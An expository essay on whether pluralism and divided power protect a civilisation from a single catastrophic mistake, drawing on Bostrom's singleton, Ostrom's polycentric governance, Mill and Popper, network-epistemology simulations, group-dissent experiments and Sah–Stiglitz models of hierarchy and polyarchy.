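# Whether disagreement and pluralism protect a society from a single catastrophic mistake

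## What is the argument that many independent actors protect a civilisation?

In a plural society or world, many actors hold authority and can disagree and act independently. These actors may be states, provinces, firms, churches or individuals. Many writers think a civilisation built this way is safer than a unified one, because one actor's error does not have to ruin the others. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) express this idea in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a paper on what it means for people to be in control of their affairs. They attribute civilisation's resilience to the variety of its peoples and institutions, which fail for unrelated reasons, so one shock cannot bring them all down at once. They compare this to a kind of insurance that ecologists find in diverse ecosystems, where species that respond differently to the same conditions make up for one another's declines.

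The opposite arrangement is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A government of Earth alone would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

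No singleton has ever existed, so nobody can compare its safety record with that of the divided world. The case for pluralism has to rest on reasoning and on smaller examples, such as states and fisheries, and some of its weaknesses come from applying those examples to a whole civilisation.

### The premises and the arithmetic

Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. Every actor, however able, sometimes makes a serious mistake.
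2. Different actors make different mistakes, or make them at different times.
3. A mistake mostly harms the actor who made it and the people under that actor's authority.
4. The actors who escaped the harm can correct the one who erred, or take its place.

The conclusion is that one mistake is less likely to bring down a civilisation of many independent actors than a civilisation run by a single actor. This does not imply that plural societies make fewer mistakes, and they may well make more.

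The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics for her work on how communities manage shared resources, gave a numerical version of this argument in 1997, in *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*. She treats every policy change as an experiment that may fail. Suppose each new rule for a coast's inshore fisheries has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If one agency governs the whole coast, one rule change in ten fails everywhere. If three independent authorities each govern a stretch, each still fails one time in ten, but all three fail together only one time in a thousand (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). (Ostrom prints 1/100, which is the figure for two authorities, but the error doesn't affect her reasoning.) In general, $n$ independent authorities that each fail with probability $p$ all fail together with probability $p^n$.

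Dividing the coast does not change the average loss. If the three stretches are equal in size, the coast can expect to lose a tenth of its fisheries to a bad rule under either arrangement. But division raises the chance that at least one stretch fails to $1 - 0.9^3$, about 27%, and lowers the chance of losing the whole coast from 10% to 0.1%. This makes the region much safer if it can live on whatever fisheries remain, but puts it in much more danger if a single failure anywhere is enough to ruin the whole coast.

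Ostrom grants that nobody can know the real failure rate of such rules, but says the advantage of parallel attempts does not depend on any particular rate. That is right so long as the attempts are independent. She also requires the fisheries to be "relatively separable".

She also argues in her paper that having several authorities makes it easier to learn which rules work. An agency that governs the whole coast tests each rule on all of it, so it has no stretch under a different rule for comparison. Its results are hard to interpret, and it is slow to change course afterwards. When three authorities use three different rules, everybody can compare the results.

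### Disagreement and divided power

People who praise pluralism often don't distinguish between disagreement, or believing different things, and divided power, or being able to act differently without one another's permission.

A society can have disagreement without divided power, or the reverse. Suppose the fishers on Ostrom's coast argue fiercely about the right size of net, but one agency sets the size for everybody. The critics may be right, but the whole coast still uses the agency's size. Now suppose that three authorities set their own rules, but all hire biologists from one school, who use the same faulty estimate of the fish stock. Power is divided, but all three authorities may overfish in the same season.

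A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, need not be monolithic. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A singleton could also arise without a central government, if every advanced culture came to accept fundamentally the same values. This second possibility stretches the ordinary sense of "a single agency" a good deal, but it is useful for judging safety, because the number of governments is a poor measure of pluralism if they would all do the same thing.

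Some premises of the argument rely on disagreement and others on divided power. Disagreement helps people notice an error, as John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper argued in defending open criticism. Divided power keeps the error from applying to everyone and leaves some people free to act differently while the dispute continues. Differences in circumstance can also help contain an error, even when people agree, since a rule that fails in cold water may succeed in warm water.

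### What counts as a single catastrophic mistake

A single catastrophic mistake is an error that is enough by itself to cause a catastrophe for a civilisation. One actor may make it alone, or many may share it. How the damage unfolds matters to the argument. Motive matters little, because a tyrant's crime and an honest blunder can do the same damage.

The error may be one ruinous act, such as a government launching nuclear weapons on a false alarm or a laboratory releasing a dangerous pathogen. The decision takes minutes or days and nobody can reverse it, so any protection has to work beforehand or while the effects are still spreading.

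It may instead be a ruinous policy that does its harm over years and that somebody could in principle stop at any point. The Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong's government launched in China in 1958, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people before the government abandoned the policy. The political scientist James C. Scott studied what such disasters have in common. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which applies his work to AI, the ingredients are an administrative drive to order society, a high-modernist ideology (roughly, great faith in scientific planning from above), a state with the power to impose the plan, and a society too weak to resist it. The paper argues that a superintelligent AI that governed everyone would meet at least two of the four conditions. It would also be a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone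 brings down the whole.

The error may also be moral. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that most societies, past and present, have been guilty of serious wrongdoing without knowing it, and that ours probably is too. His example is the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but still owned slaves and crucified people. Williams grants that the abolition was progress, but says the Romans didn't see how much more was needed. An error like theirs is terrible while it lasts, but later generations can recognise it and stop. It becomes a catastrophe for the whole future only if something prevents them from doing so, such as a regime that permanently fixes its own values in place.

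The economist Robin Hanson's worries about world government match these cases fairly closely. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he lists fears that such a government might rot, commit civilisational suicide, or decide to stop people from colonising the universe. Rot is a slow failure of policy, while suicide could be a single act. A ban on colonisation would be a choice about values that might close off most of the future. Hanson came to worry most about a world government that is competent but has the wrong values, a problem that better administration would not solve.

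How much a civilisation loses is a separate matter from whether it can recover. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but Europe recovered. An irreversible catastrophe, such as extinction or permanent tyranny, is one from which the whole civilisation cannot recover. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) calls the risk of such a catastrophe an "existential risk", meaning one that threatens the entire future of humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction between recoverable and irreversible disasters that involve AI. A civilisation-wide catastrophe requires a mechanism with large enough effects, and safeguards that fail to prevent or contain them. A permanent end requires more, because even a widespread catastrophe may leave enough people, knowledge, infrastructure and working institutions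 to rebuild.

A catastrophe can be permanent without ending civilisation, as when a people is exterminated. So even where the argument from pluralism succeeds, it shows only that civilisation as a whole would survive, possibly with appalling losses.

### What limits one state's failure

The fourth premise, that others can correct or replace whoever errs, needs some account of how they do it. Bostrom gives a short one in his note on singletons. He lists five processes that limit how destructive "certain kinds of failures" can be in a less coordinated world. He gives no historical examples, but they are easy to find.

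A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. The Soviet Union's planned economy grew quickly for decades but then increasingly lagged behind the West's, and this helped push its leaders into reform in the 1980s. Competition also puts pressure on rulers who would rather ignore it. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), observes that totalitarian states with freer neighbours must let in outside influences or fall dangerously far behind.

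Other states may intervene. Vietnam launched a full-scale invasion of Cambodia in December 1978 and drove the Khmer Rouge from power within weeks. It acted mainly in response to Khmer Rouge attacks across the border. By then the regime had killed well over a million people.

Some people may leave. Around three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Leaving rescued them and deprived a bad government of doctors and engineers. But a determined state can close this exit, as East Germany did with the wall.

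A society may acquire technology and science from abroad. After the change of regime in 1868, Japan's government hired foreign engineers and teachers, and within a few decades the country caught up on techniques that others had taken much longer to develop. Ostrom (1999) describes the same process among villages that share a forest or a fishery. Migrants bring rules from other places, and trade lets people see which neighbours are managing better.

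Finally, a flourishing society elsewhere may be a model for reform or revolution. In 1978 senior Chinese officials toured western Europe and Japan, saw how far ahead those economies were, and came home more willing to change their own.

All five processes depend on something outside the society, and a singleton has nothing outside it. Bostrom concludes that they would not operate in a bad singleton: "All the eggs are in one basket." A singleton might still have elections, courts and a free press, and he adds that a good one could reduce the hazard by deliberately keeping different societies and regions within it. But the singleton itself would have to maintain these protections, and one that has gone bad is the least likely to do so. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* cites Francis Fukuyama's work on political decay, in which once-effective institutions grow rigid or are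 captured by the interests they existed to serve, and points out that such decay is hard to detect from within. People often discover it by comparing their society with others. Bostrom also thinks that a good singleton could solve problems, such as arms races, that a divided world may be unable to solve.

The five processes are also slow. An invasion can succeed within weeks, as Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia did, but it began more than three years after the Khmer Rouge took power. The other four processes usually take years or decades. All five can help against ruinous policies, and perhaps against moral errors, where people in one society can learn from another that some practice is neither natural nor necessary. They are useless against a single act that does its damage within hours, so pluralism would have to protect against such an act in some other way, if it can at all.

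### The conditions

The argument is only as good as five conditions, and each of them can fail.

The argument requires errors to be independent. The figure of one in a thousand for Ostrom's coast assumes that a failure on one stretch doesn't make a failure on the next more likely. If all three authorities act on the same bad forecast, the chance of losing the whole coast goes back to one in ten, and it would still be one in ten with thirty authorities. In making this argument, Chin and colleagues warn that when many institutions hand their decisions to a few similar AI models, mistakes that were once scattered among many people become shared.

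This protection also depends on errors staying local. Ostrom's fisheries example assumes that a bad rule on one stretch doesn't harm the fish on the next. But real resources often extend beyond the area that any one group governs. Ostrom notes that a local group that governs only part of a large resource may be unable to keep out people who reject its rules, and then has no incentive to limit its own use. Epidemics and radioactive clouds cross borders even more easily.

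Independent actors can correct an error only if someone can see it. Trial and error gives quick feedback about rules that plainly do not work, but as Ostrom says, feedback is not always quick when human action affects the environment only after a long delay. A faulty practice can look successful for a generation, and others may copy it in the meantime. Moral errors are even harder to see, because the people who would have to notice them are judging by the faulty standard.

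Actors that avoid an error can correct it only if they survive it, even if those that make it do not. They also need enough knowledge and equipment to act on what they have learned, and the freedom to do so. Under a permanent worldwide tyranny, many people would survive, but none would be able to replace the government.

This protection also depends on people responding faster than the harm develops. Ostrom warns that some self-governing groups may be unable to adapt fast enough to prevent the collapse of the resource they live on. But a community that changes its rules too often learns little from each change before it makes the next.

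These conditions conflict in at least one way. Actors who never communicate make their mistakes independently, but each must learn everything from its own failures, and Ostrom expects some to fail entirely. Actors who trade, travel and read one another's reports can learn from a neighbour's disaster without suffering it, but the same contacts spread bad ideas as readily as good ones, and sometimes spread the damage itself. Ostrom's preferred way of managing this conflict is polycentric governance, in which several overlapping centres of authority govern at different scales, each formally independent of the others. The overlap lets news of a successful rule spread and gives a small unit in trouble a larger one to call on. She does not claim that such systems find the best rules, and expects no system of government to do so.

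## Does disagreement help people notice a mistake in time?

People can correct a mistake only if somebody notices it early enough for a correction to help. Defenders of open disagreement think that people are poor judges of their own plans, and that opponents will find faults the planners missed.

### The case for criticism

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument in 1859, in the second chapter of *On Liberty*. He argues that everyone is fallible, but someone who silences an opinion because it is false assumes that he cannot be wrong about it, and stops everyone else from judging for themselves. Mill says a government that suppresses an opinion as harmful, without claiming to be certain it is false, still assumes its own infallibility, because people can be just as wrong about whether an opinion is harmful as about whether it is true.

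Mill argues that if a silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct an error. If it is partly true, they lose the part that their own view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to defend their beliefs forget the reasons for them. He thinks people may act on their best judgement without being certain, provided that anyone is free to contest it, because fallible people can have no better assurance of being right. He adds that experience alone won't correct their mistakes, because people must also argue about what it means.

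Mill argues that persecution can defeat the truth. He points out that reformers challenged the Catholic Church many times before Luther, and the authorities put them down. He claims only that over the ages someone will generally rediscover a true opinion, and a mistake could do its damage before then.

To keep mistakes small, Karl Popper recommends "piecemeal social engineering" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Reformers change one institution at a time and watch the results, instead of rebuilding society to a blueprint. When a small reform goes wrong, people can usually find the cause and undo it, but if a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change did what. Popper also thought that wholesale redesign tends to silence critics. It takes years and hurts many people, so the planners get used to ignoring complaints, including justified ones. For example,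 Mao dismissed his defence minister for criticising the Great Leap Forward.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that any official could weigh all the consequences of a policy. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argues that rival agencies and interest groups do this better together, because each is a watchdog for some value the others neglect. The engineers who plan a road may not consider the marsh it crosses, but anglers and the wildlife service will. Lindblom says watchdogs can protect an interest by repairing damage others have done or by preventing it.

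He admits that some interests lack a strong enough watchdog. This gap is serious for irreversible catastrophes, because most of the people who would lose from one have not been born and so cannot organise.

### How much should scientists tell one another?

These arguments don't show how large the benefit of disagreement is, or whether people can discuss a question too much. Philosophers have studied the second problem with simple computer models, in a field called network epistemology. Zollman (2025) defines it as the study of how the structure of a social network influences which beliefs people acquire, pass on and abandon.

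One of the best-known models comes from an earlier paper by the same philosopher, Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). It begins with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but these two each get an unlucky result, of a kind that has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

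By Bayes's rule, each bad result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, about 1.94. Her own bad result cuts them to 1.29, a probability of about 0.56, so she would carry on. But when she hears of her colleague's bad result, the odds fall to 0.86 and the probability to 0.46, and she gives up. Nobody is then using the new treatment, and the researchers learn nothing about it from further work on the old one, so they have lost a better treatment for good. The chance of two bad results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

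Zollman then simulates larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better. In every round, those whose degree of belief is above one half try the new method, and the rest use the old one. The scientists see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs. A run ends when everyone is using the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

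Zollman compares three networks of scientists. In a cycle, the scientists sit in a ring and each hears only from their two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one member also hears from, and reports to, everybody. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. When the new method is better, the cycle finds this out most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six scientists and found a similar pattern. Among networks of six, the share of possible connections in use predicted success better than any other common measure, and fewer connections were better.

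The reason is that a run of unlucky results influences fewer scientists in a sparse network. When the new method did worse than expected, about four times as many scientists switched in a highly connected network as in a sparse one. When only one scientist was still using it, the connected network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it by the next round. Sparse communication keeps a correct minority working long enough for better evidence to arrive. But good results also spread more slowly, so the sparse networks took much longer to reach the truth.

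This seems to support keeping a civilisation's parts somewhat ignorant of one another only when the problem they face is especially hard. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model with a much wider range of settings and found that the benefit disappears for easier problems. In Zollman's simulations, the old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten scientists who each make 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage falls below two percentage points once the new method succeeds 51% of the time, and is gone at 52.5%.

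The advantage also shrinks when scientists collect more data before they update, or when there are more of them. In a community of 100, even with Zollman's tiny difference between the methods, the complete network found the truth in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them. The cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Few people would wait about a hundred times as long to gain less than one percentage point of reliability, especially in an emergency.

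Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to withhold data from people just when data are scarce. They suggest it would be better for some researchers to be stubborn or curious enough to keep testing the unpopular theory, and for the community to demand more data before it accepts or rejects anything. In a 2016 preprint, they called reduced connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version concludes more mildly that the results should lower our confidence in the effect to some degree, partly because nobody knows which real communities resemble which models.

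One result that holds across these models is that a community needs some diversity of belief for a time. A defender of pluralism needs only this result. Somebody has to keep testing the unpopular option, and having several independent sources of money and authority makes that more likely, but it doesn't require withholding information from anyone.

### Experiments on dissent in groups

The scientists in these models always report their results honestly and update their beliefs correctly, but real people often fail to mention what they know. Psychologists study this with a puzzle called a hidden profile, in which a group has enough information to find the best option but no member has enough alone.

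In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. The best of the four candidates had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others had four strengths and six weaknesses each. But each student saw only part of this information, so the best candidate appeared to have three strengths and three weaknesses, while the others appeared to have four strengths and two weaknesses each. The students stated their preferences privately, and the experimenters used these to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. Each group then had to reach a unanimous decision. In a control condition, every member received all the information.

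| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Members had full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Members all preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The groups in the third row did better than the unanimous ones although nobody in them began with the right answer, so the benefit cannot have come from a well-informed dissenter who won the others over. The videotapes suggest that it came from longer and fuller discussion. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, against 15 for the unanimous groups, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. They were also less inclined to keep repeating facts that everybody knew or that suited their own candidate. In one unanimous group, the members exchanged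 no information at all. They announced their preferences and chose the candidate they all liked.

The effect of disagreement among people who were all wrong is not well established. It barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and the first study to look for it, by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, did not find it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think that the earlier experiment failed to produce enough real disagreement. Even in their own experiment, about three-quarters of the groups in which everyone was wrong still chose badly. The students also had advantages that political opponents usually lack, since they shared a goal, knew that a correct answer existed and had as much time as they wanted to find it.

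A united organisation might try to create dissent by appointing a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the majority. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared such critics with sincere ones. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), adapted from a book of hers, describes one experiment about how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others also preferred a low award. A fourth person either agreed or argued for a high one, sometimes sincerely and sometimes because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere and assigned critics used identical arguments, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about the critic.

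Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison, an assigned critic seemed mainly to make people reinforce the view they already held. In their own experiment, sincere dissenters led people to produce more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did, whether or not participants were told what the devil's advocate really thought. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found, among 201 employees and managers, that real disagreement did more than an appointed critic to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

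Appointed critics are still better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that devil's advocates improve group decisions, though some of the improvement may come from the structured discussion that accompanies them. But the difference between appointed and sincere critics favours a plural society, because real rivals believe their own objections, and a singleton could not reproduce that however many official critics it appointed.

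### Critics whom nobody hears

Participants in these experiments sit in one room and have to agree before they can leave, but in a large society a critic may be right and have no influence on the people who decide.

In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled one way this happens by adding two kinds of agent to Zollman's model. Policy makers listen to some or all of the scientists but do no research. A propagandist watches all the scientists and talks to all the policy makers. Even when one method is better, some honest studies will favour the other by chance, and the propagandist passes on only those. The scientists may then agree on the truth while the policy makers become confident of the opposite. The tobacco industry used this tactic, among others, to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, drawing on material that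 open debate had produced.

People may also stop listening to those who disagree with them. In the model in O'Connor and Weatherall's *Scientific Polarization* (2017), scientists trust other people's evidence less the further those people's beliefs are from their own. With enough mistrust, the community can split permanently into one faction that is sure of the truth and another that keeps using the worse method and ignores the evidence that would change its mind. According to *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), which tests variations on this model, milder distrust makes a community take longer to reach the truth.

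Groups can stay opposed even while they keep talking. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a dispute between two eighteenth-century theories of combustion. On the older theory, a burning substance should get lighter because it releases phlogiston, while on the newer theory it should get heavier because it takes up oxygen. Eight scientists observed the change in mass, which favoured the oxygen theory. Eight others observed only the uptake of gas, about which the two theories made the same prediction.

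When the groups told each other only what each theory predicted, the first group came to favour oxygen and the second phlogiston. When they also said how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen. So critics may need to explain which theory their evidence supports, as well as what each theory implies. Sharing these preferences worked here because the group with decisive evidence was right. A group that was confident and wrong could presumably spread its error in the same way.

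### When doing nothing is the mistake

Besides adopting a bad plan or clinging to a bad belief, a society can make the mistake of doing nothing, for example while an epidemic spreads. Prolonged disagreement makes that mistake more likely.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis explains how disagreement can block a change in policy. A veto player is a person or body that must consent before a policy can change, such as a president, a legislative chamber or a coalition party. Suppose a country spends nothing on preparing for epidemics, and three coalition parties would ideally spend 4, 6 and 10 billion a year. Each will accept any sum up to twice its ideal, because that is at least as close to its ideal as zero is. All three can therefore agree on any sum up to 8 billion. If a fourth party joins whose ideal is 1 billion, they can agree on 2 billion at most. If a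 fifth joins that is content with zero, they can't agree on any spending at all.

Adding a veto player can shrink the set of changes that everyone will accept or leave it the same, but can never enlarge it. A party with an ideal of 7 billion would have left the set the same here, so the spread of opinion matters as well as the number of players. Tsebelis does not treat this stability as good or bad in itself. It hinders sensible reforms as well as foolish ones.

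The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth is the usual example of dissent preventing a government from acting. A single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Only one session completed its business during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III in the eighteenth century, partly because foreign powers bribed deputies to use the veto. The country could not reform its army or taxes, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided it up.

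Disagreement causes this kind of paralysis when people need one another's consent to act. Where power is divided among governments that can act alone, deadlock in one doesn't stop the others from closing their borders or developing a vaccine. But this independence also lets a reckless actor go ahead over everyone else's objections.

### Learning when nobody survives

A more basic objection to Popper's and Lindblom's arguments is that people can learn from an error only if they survive it. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that nobody can deal with existential risks by waiting to see what happens and learning from experience. Even the unluckiest scientists in Zollman's model are still there for the next round, but after human extinction nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

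Popper's method of small steps is safe only if each step is reversible and its effects show up before the next one. Some dangers build up unnoticed until they pass a threshold, so a long series of harmless trials may give people false confidence.

Popper gives a better reply in *Objective Knowledge* (1972), where he compares Einstein with an amoeba. Both proceed by trial and error, but the amoeba may die of its mistake, whereas Einstein, like other people, can put a theory into words, look for its faults and discard it before it does him harm. Mill's argument works in the same way, because a critic can attack a plan before anyone carries it out. Lindblom's watchdogs can also work this way when they act before an injury occurs.

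The American nuclear weapons programme is an example of people checking for a catastrophic mistake in time. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could safely settle the question by experiment. Before the first test in 1945, Hans Bethe and others calculated that the air would lose heat too quickly for such a reaction to sustain itself.

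But calculations can be wrong. In 1954 the same programme tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. People survived this mistake and could identify it afterwards. In both cases secrecy kept the number of possible critics small. More critics might have caught the lithium mistake.

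So the reply succeeds in part. Disagreement can prevent an irreversible mistake if somebody foresees it and can make a convincing case without a past disaster as evidence. This is hard because most warnings of disaster turn out to be false, and a society that heeded all of them would get little done. The critics must also persuade everyone who could carry out the plan. If ten laboratories can each run a dangerous experiment, the critics must convince all ten.

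## When do more decision-makers lower the risk, and when do they raise it?

Ten laboratories that can each run a dangerous experiment may be safer than one or far more dangerous, depending on how many of them have to make a mistake before everyone is harmed.

### Ten actors with a one-in-ten chance of error

Suppose a civilisation has ten independent actors, and each has a 10% chance of making a ruinous error in the next century. If one equally fallible ruler governed everyone instead, the risk of ruin would be 10%. With ten actors, the risk depends on how many of these errors the civilisation can survive.

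If each of $n$ actors errs with probability $p$, the chance that exactly $k$ of them err is

$$\binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ actors out of $n$. There are 210 ways to pick six out of ten, so the chance of exactly six errors is 210 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.014%. If the civilisation falls when six or more actors err, its risk is the sum of the chances of six, seven, eight, nine and ten errors:

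$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.00015$$

If ten actors each have an independent 10% chance of making a catastrophic error, and ruin requires at least six of them to err, the risk of ruin is about 0.015%, or one chance in 6,800. But if a single error is enough, the civilisation survives only if all ten avoid one. The chance of that is $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, so the risk of ruin is 65%.

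| Errors needed to ruin everyone | Risk with ten actors | Risk with one ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 10% |

In this example, ten actors are safer than one ruler if the civilisation can survive the failure of any two of them, and more dangerous if it can't.

Adding more actors makes the difference larger. If each has a 10% chance of error and one error is enough, the risk is 88% with twenty actors and 99.5% with fifty. For ten actors to keep the risk to 10%, each would need a chance of error of about 1%. With very many actors, each with a 10% chance of error, almost exactly a tenth will fail. A civilisation that can survive losing a fifth of its actors is then almost certainly safe, and one that can survive losing only a twentieth is almost certainly doomed.

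The figures in the table cover one century. Over ten centuries, a single ruler with the same 10% risk in each has a 65% chance of ruining everything. If it takes six errors in the same century to ruin the ten-actor civilisation, and the survivors always restore or replace failed actors before the next century begins, its risk over ten centuries is only about 0.15%. But if failed actors are never restored or replaced, each has a 65% chance of failing within ten centuries, and the chance that six or more have failed by then is about 75%, which is worse than under the single ruler. In the long run, then, most of the protection comes from the survivors' ability to restore or replace the actors that fail.

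All these figures assume independent errors, and a cause that several actors share could change them enormously.

### The power to start things and the power to stop them

In the example so far, each actor controls its own fate. But often several people have a say over the same decision, and the risk depends on how many of them have to agree. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging such decisions.

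An organisation has to choose among good and bad projects, and two people judge each one. The judges make mistakes, but they approve good projects more often than bad ones. They can tell each other only whether they approve. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both judges approve it. In a polyarchy, either judge can adopt a project alone, even if the other has rejected it.

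If each judge approves a certain kind of project with probability $p$, the hierarchy adopts it with probability $p^2$. The polyarchy adopts it if the first judge approves, or if the first rejects it and the second approves, which has probability $p + (1-p)p = p(2-p)$. Suppose each judge approves 20% of bad projects and 80% of good ones.

| Arrangement | Bad projects adopted | Good projects adopted |
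|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 80% |
| Hierarchy (both must approve) | 4% | 64% |
| Polyarchy (either may approve) | 36% | 96% |

The two arrangements differ only when the judges disagree, because the hierarchy then rejects the project and the polyarchy adopts it. So the polyarchy is better if projects that split the judges are worth having on average. In symbols, this is true when

$$\alpha x_1 p_1(1-p_1) > (1-\alpha) x_2 p_2(1-p_2)$$

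where $\alpha$ is the share of projects that are good, $x_1$ is the gain from a good one, $x_2$ is the loss from a bad one, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that a judge approves a good project and a bad one.

If half the projects are good, and a bad one loses as much as a good one gains, all three arrangements in the table do equally well. If a bad project instead loses ten times as much as a good one gains, the hierarchy gains 0.12 per project considered, while the single judge loses 0.6 and the polyarchy loses 1.32, with the gain from a good project counted as 1.

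Despite its name, the hierarchy is closer to a constitution with separated powers than to a dictatorship, because either judge can block a project. It follows a veto rule, under which an action goes ahead only if every decision-maker, or a set number of them, agrees. The polyarchy follows an any-one-can-act rule, under which one decision-maker's choice is enough. A dictator is like the single judge and falls between these two rules.

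People who recommend divided power need to say whether they mean the power to start things or the power to stop them. Suppose each of ten actors has a 10% chance of mistaking a ruinous act for a safe one. A single ruler would go ahead 10% of the time. If any of the ten may act alone, at least one will go ahead 65% of the time, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If all ten must agree, the chance falls to one in ten billion. That last figure is unreliable, because people looking at the same evidence rarely err independently.

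Letting people start things without others' approval also has great benefits. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, recalls that when photocopying became feasible, almost every major office-equipment company other than Xerox failed to see a market for it. If the companies had needed one another's approval, or if there had been only one company, photocopiers would probably have arrived later. Sah thinks experts are especially likely to reject very good ideas when they are unfamiliar, so a society that gave everyone a veto over everything would lose many of its best ideas.

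A society can often do better with a rule between these extremes. Sah models a committee that adopts a project if at least $k$ of its $n$ members approve it, and derives a formula for the best $k$. Suppose again that half the projects are good and that each judge is right 80% of the time, but that a bad project now loses 100 times as much as a good one gains. The committee should then adopt a project only if the odds that it is good are better than 100 to 1. Each approval multiplies those odds by four, and each rejection divides them by four, so the odds are 64 to 1 if approvals outnumber rejections by three and 256 to 1 if they outnumber them by four. A committee of ten should therefore require seven approvals. It will adopt 88% of good projects and 0.09% of bad ones. The best unanimous panel, which has five members, adopts only about 0.03% of bad projects but also only 33% of good ones.

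Most real organisations mix the two arrangements. Sah and Stiglitz loosely describe a market economy as a polyarchy of hierarchies, in which each firm has its own internal checks but doesn't need another firm's permission. With $m$ firms and $n$ layers of approval in each, the chance that some firm adopts a project is $1-(1-p^n)^m$. Two firms with two judges each would adopt 87% of good projects and 8% of bad ones, which beats a single judge on both counts. But if 100 such firms all consider the same bad project, there is a 98% chance that at least one adopts it, even though each has a 96% chance of rejecting it. This hardly matters if the project is a bad restaurant and its owner bears the loss, but it would be a disaster if the project could release a new pathogen.

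Sah points out that people may become more careful when they know that nobody will check their decision. A sensible judge in a polyarchy should also expect that others have already turned down some of the projects on offer. Both considerations should make judges stricter, so the figures above may exaggerate the danger. But to be strict enough, judges have to care about losses to strangers and know roughly how many others could act.

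### Why central control is a gamble

Sah also considers what happens when a few people govern a whole society and some of them govern badly. He assumes nobody can reliably tell beforehand which leaders and officials will govern well. He compares society's capital, including its people's skills, to a fortune divided equally among investment managers who act independently. If the managers are drawn at random from the same pool, the fortune's expected value doesn't depend on how many there are, but the fortune is more volatile when there are few.

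For example, suppose the fortune is 100, and each manager is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40%. The expected result is 105. A single manager ends up with either 150 or 60. If ten managers each invest a tenth, their results partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total falls from 45 to about 14.

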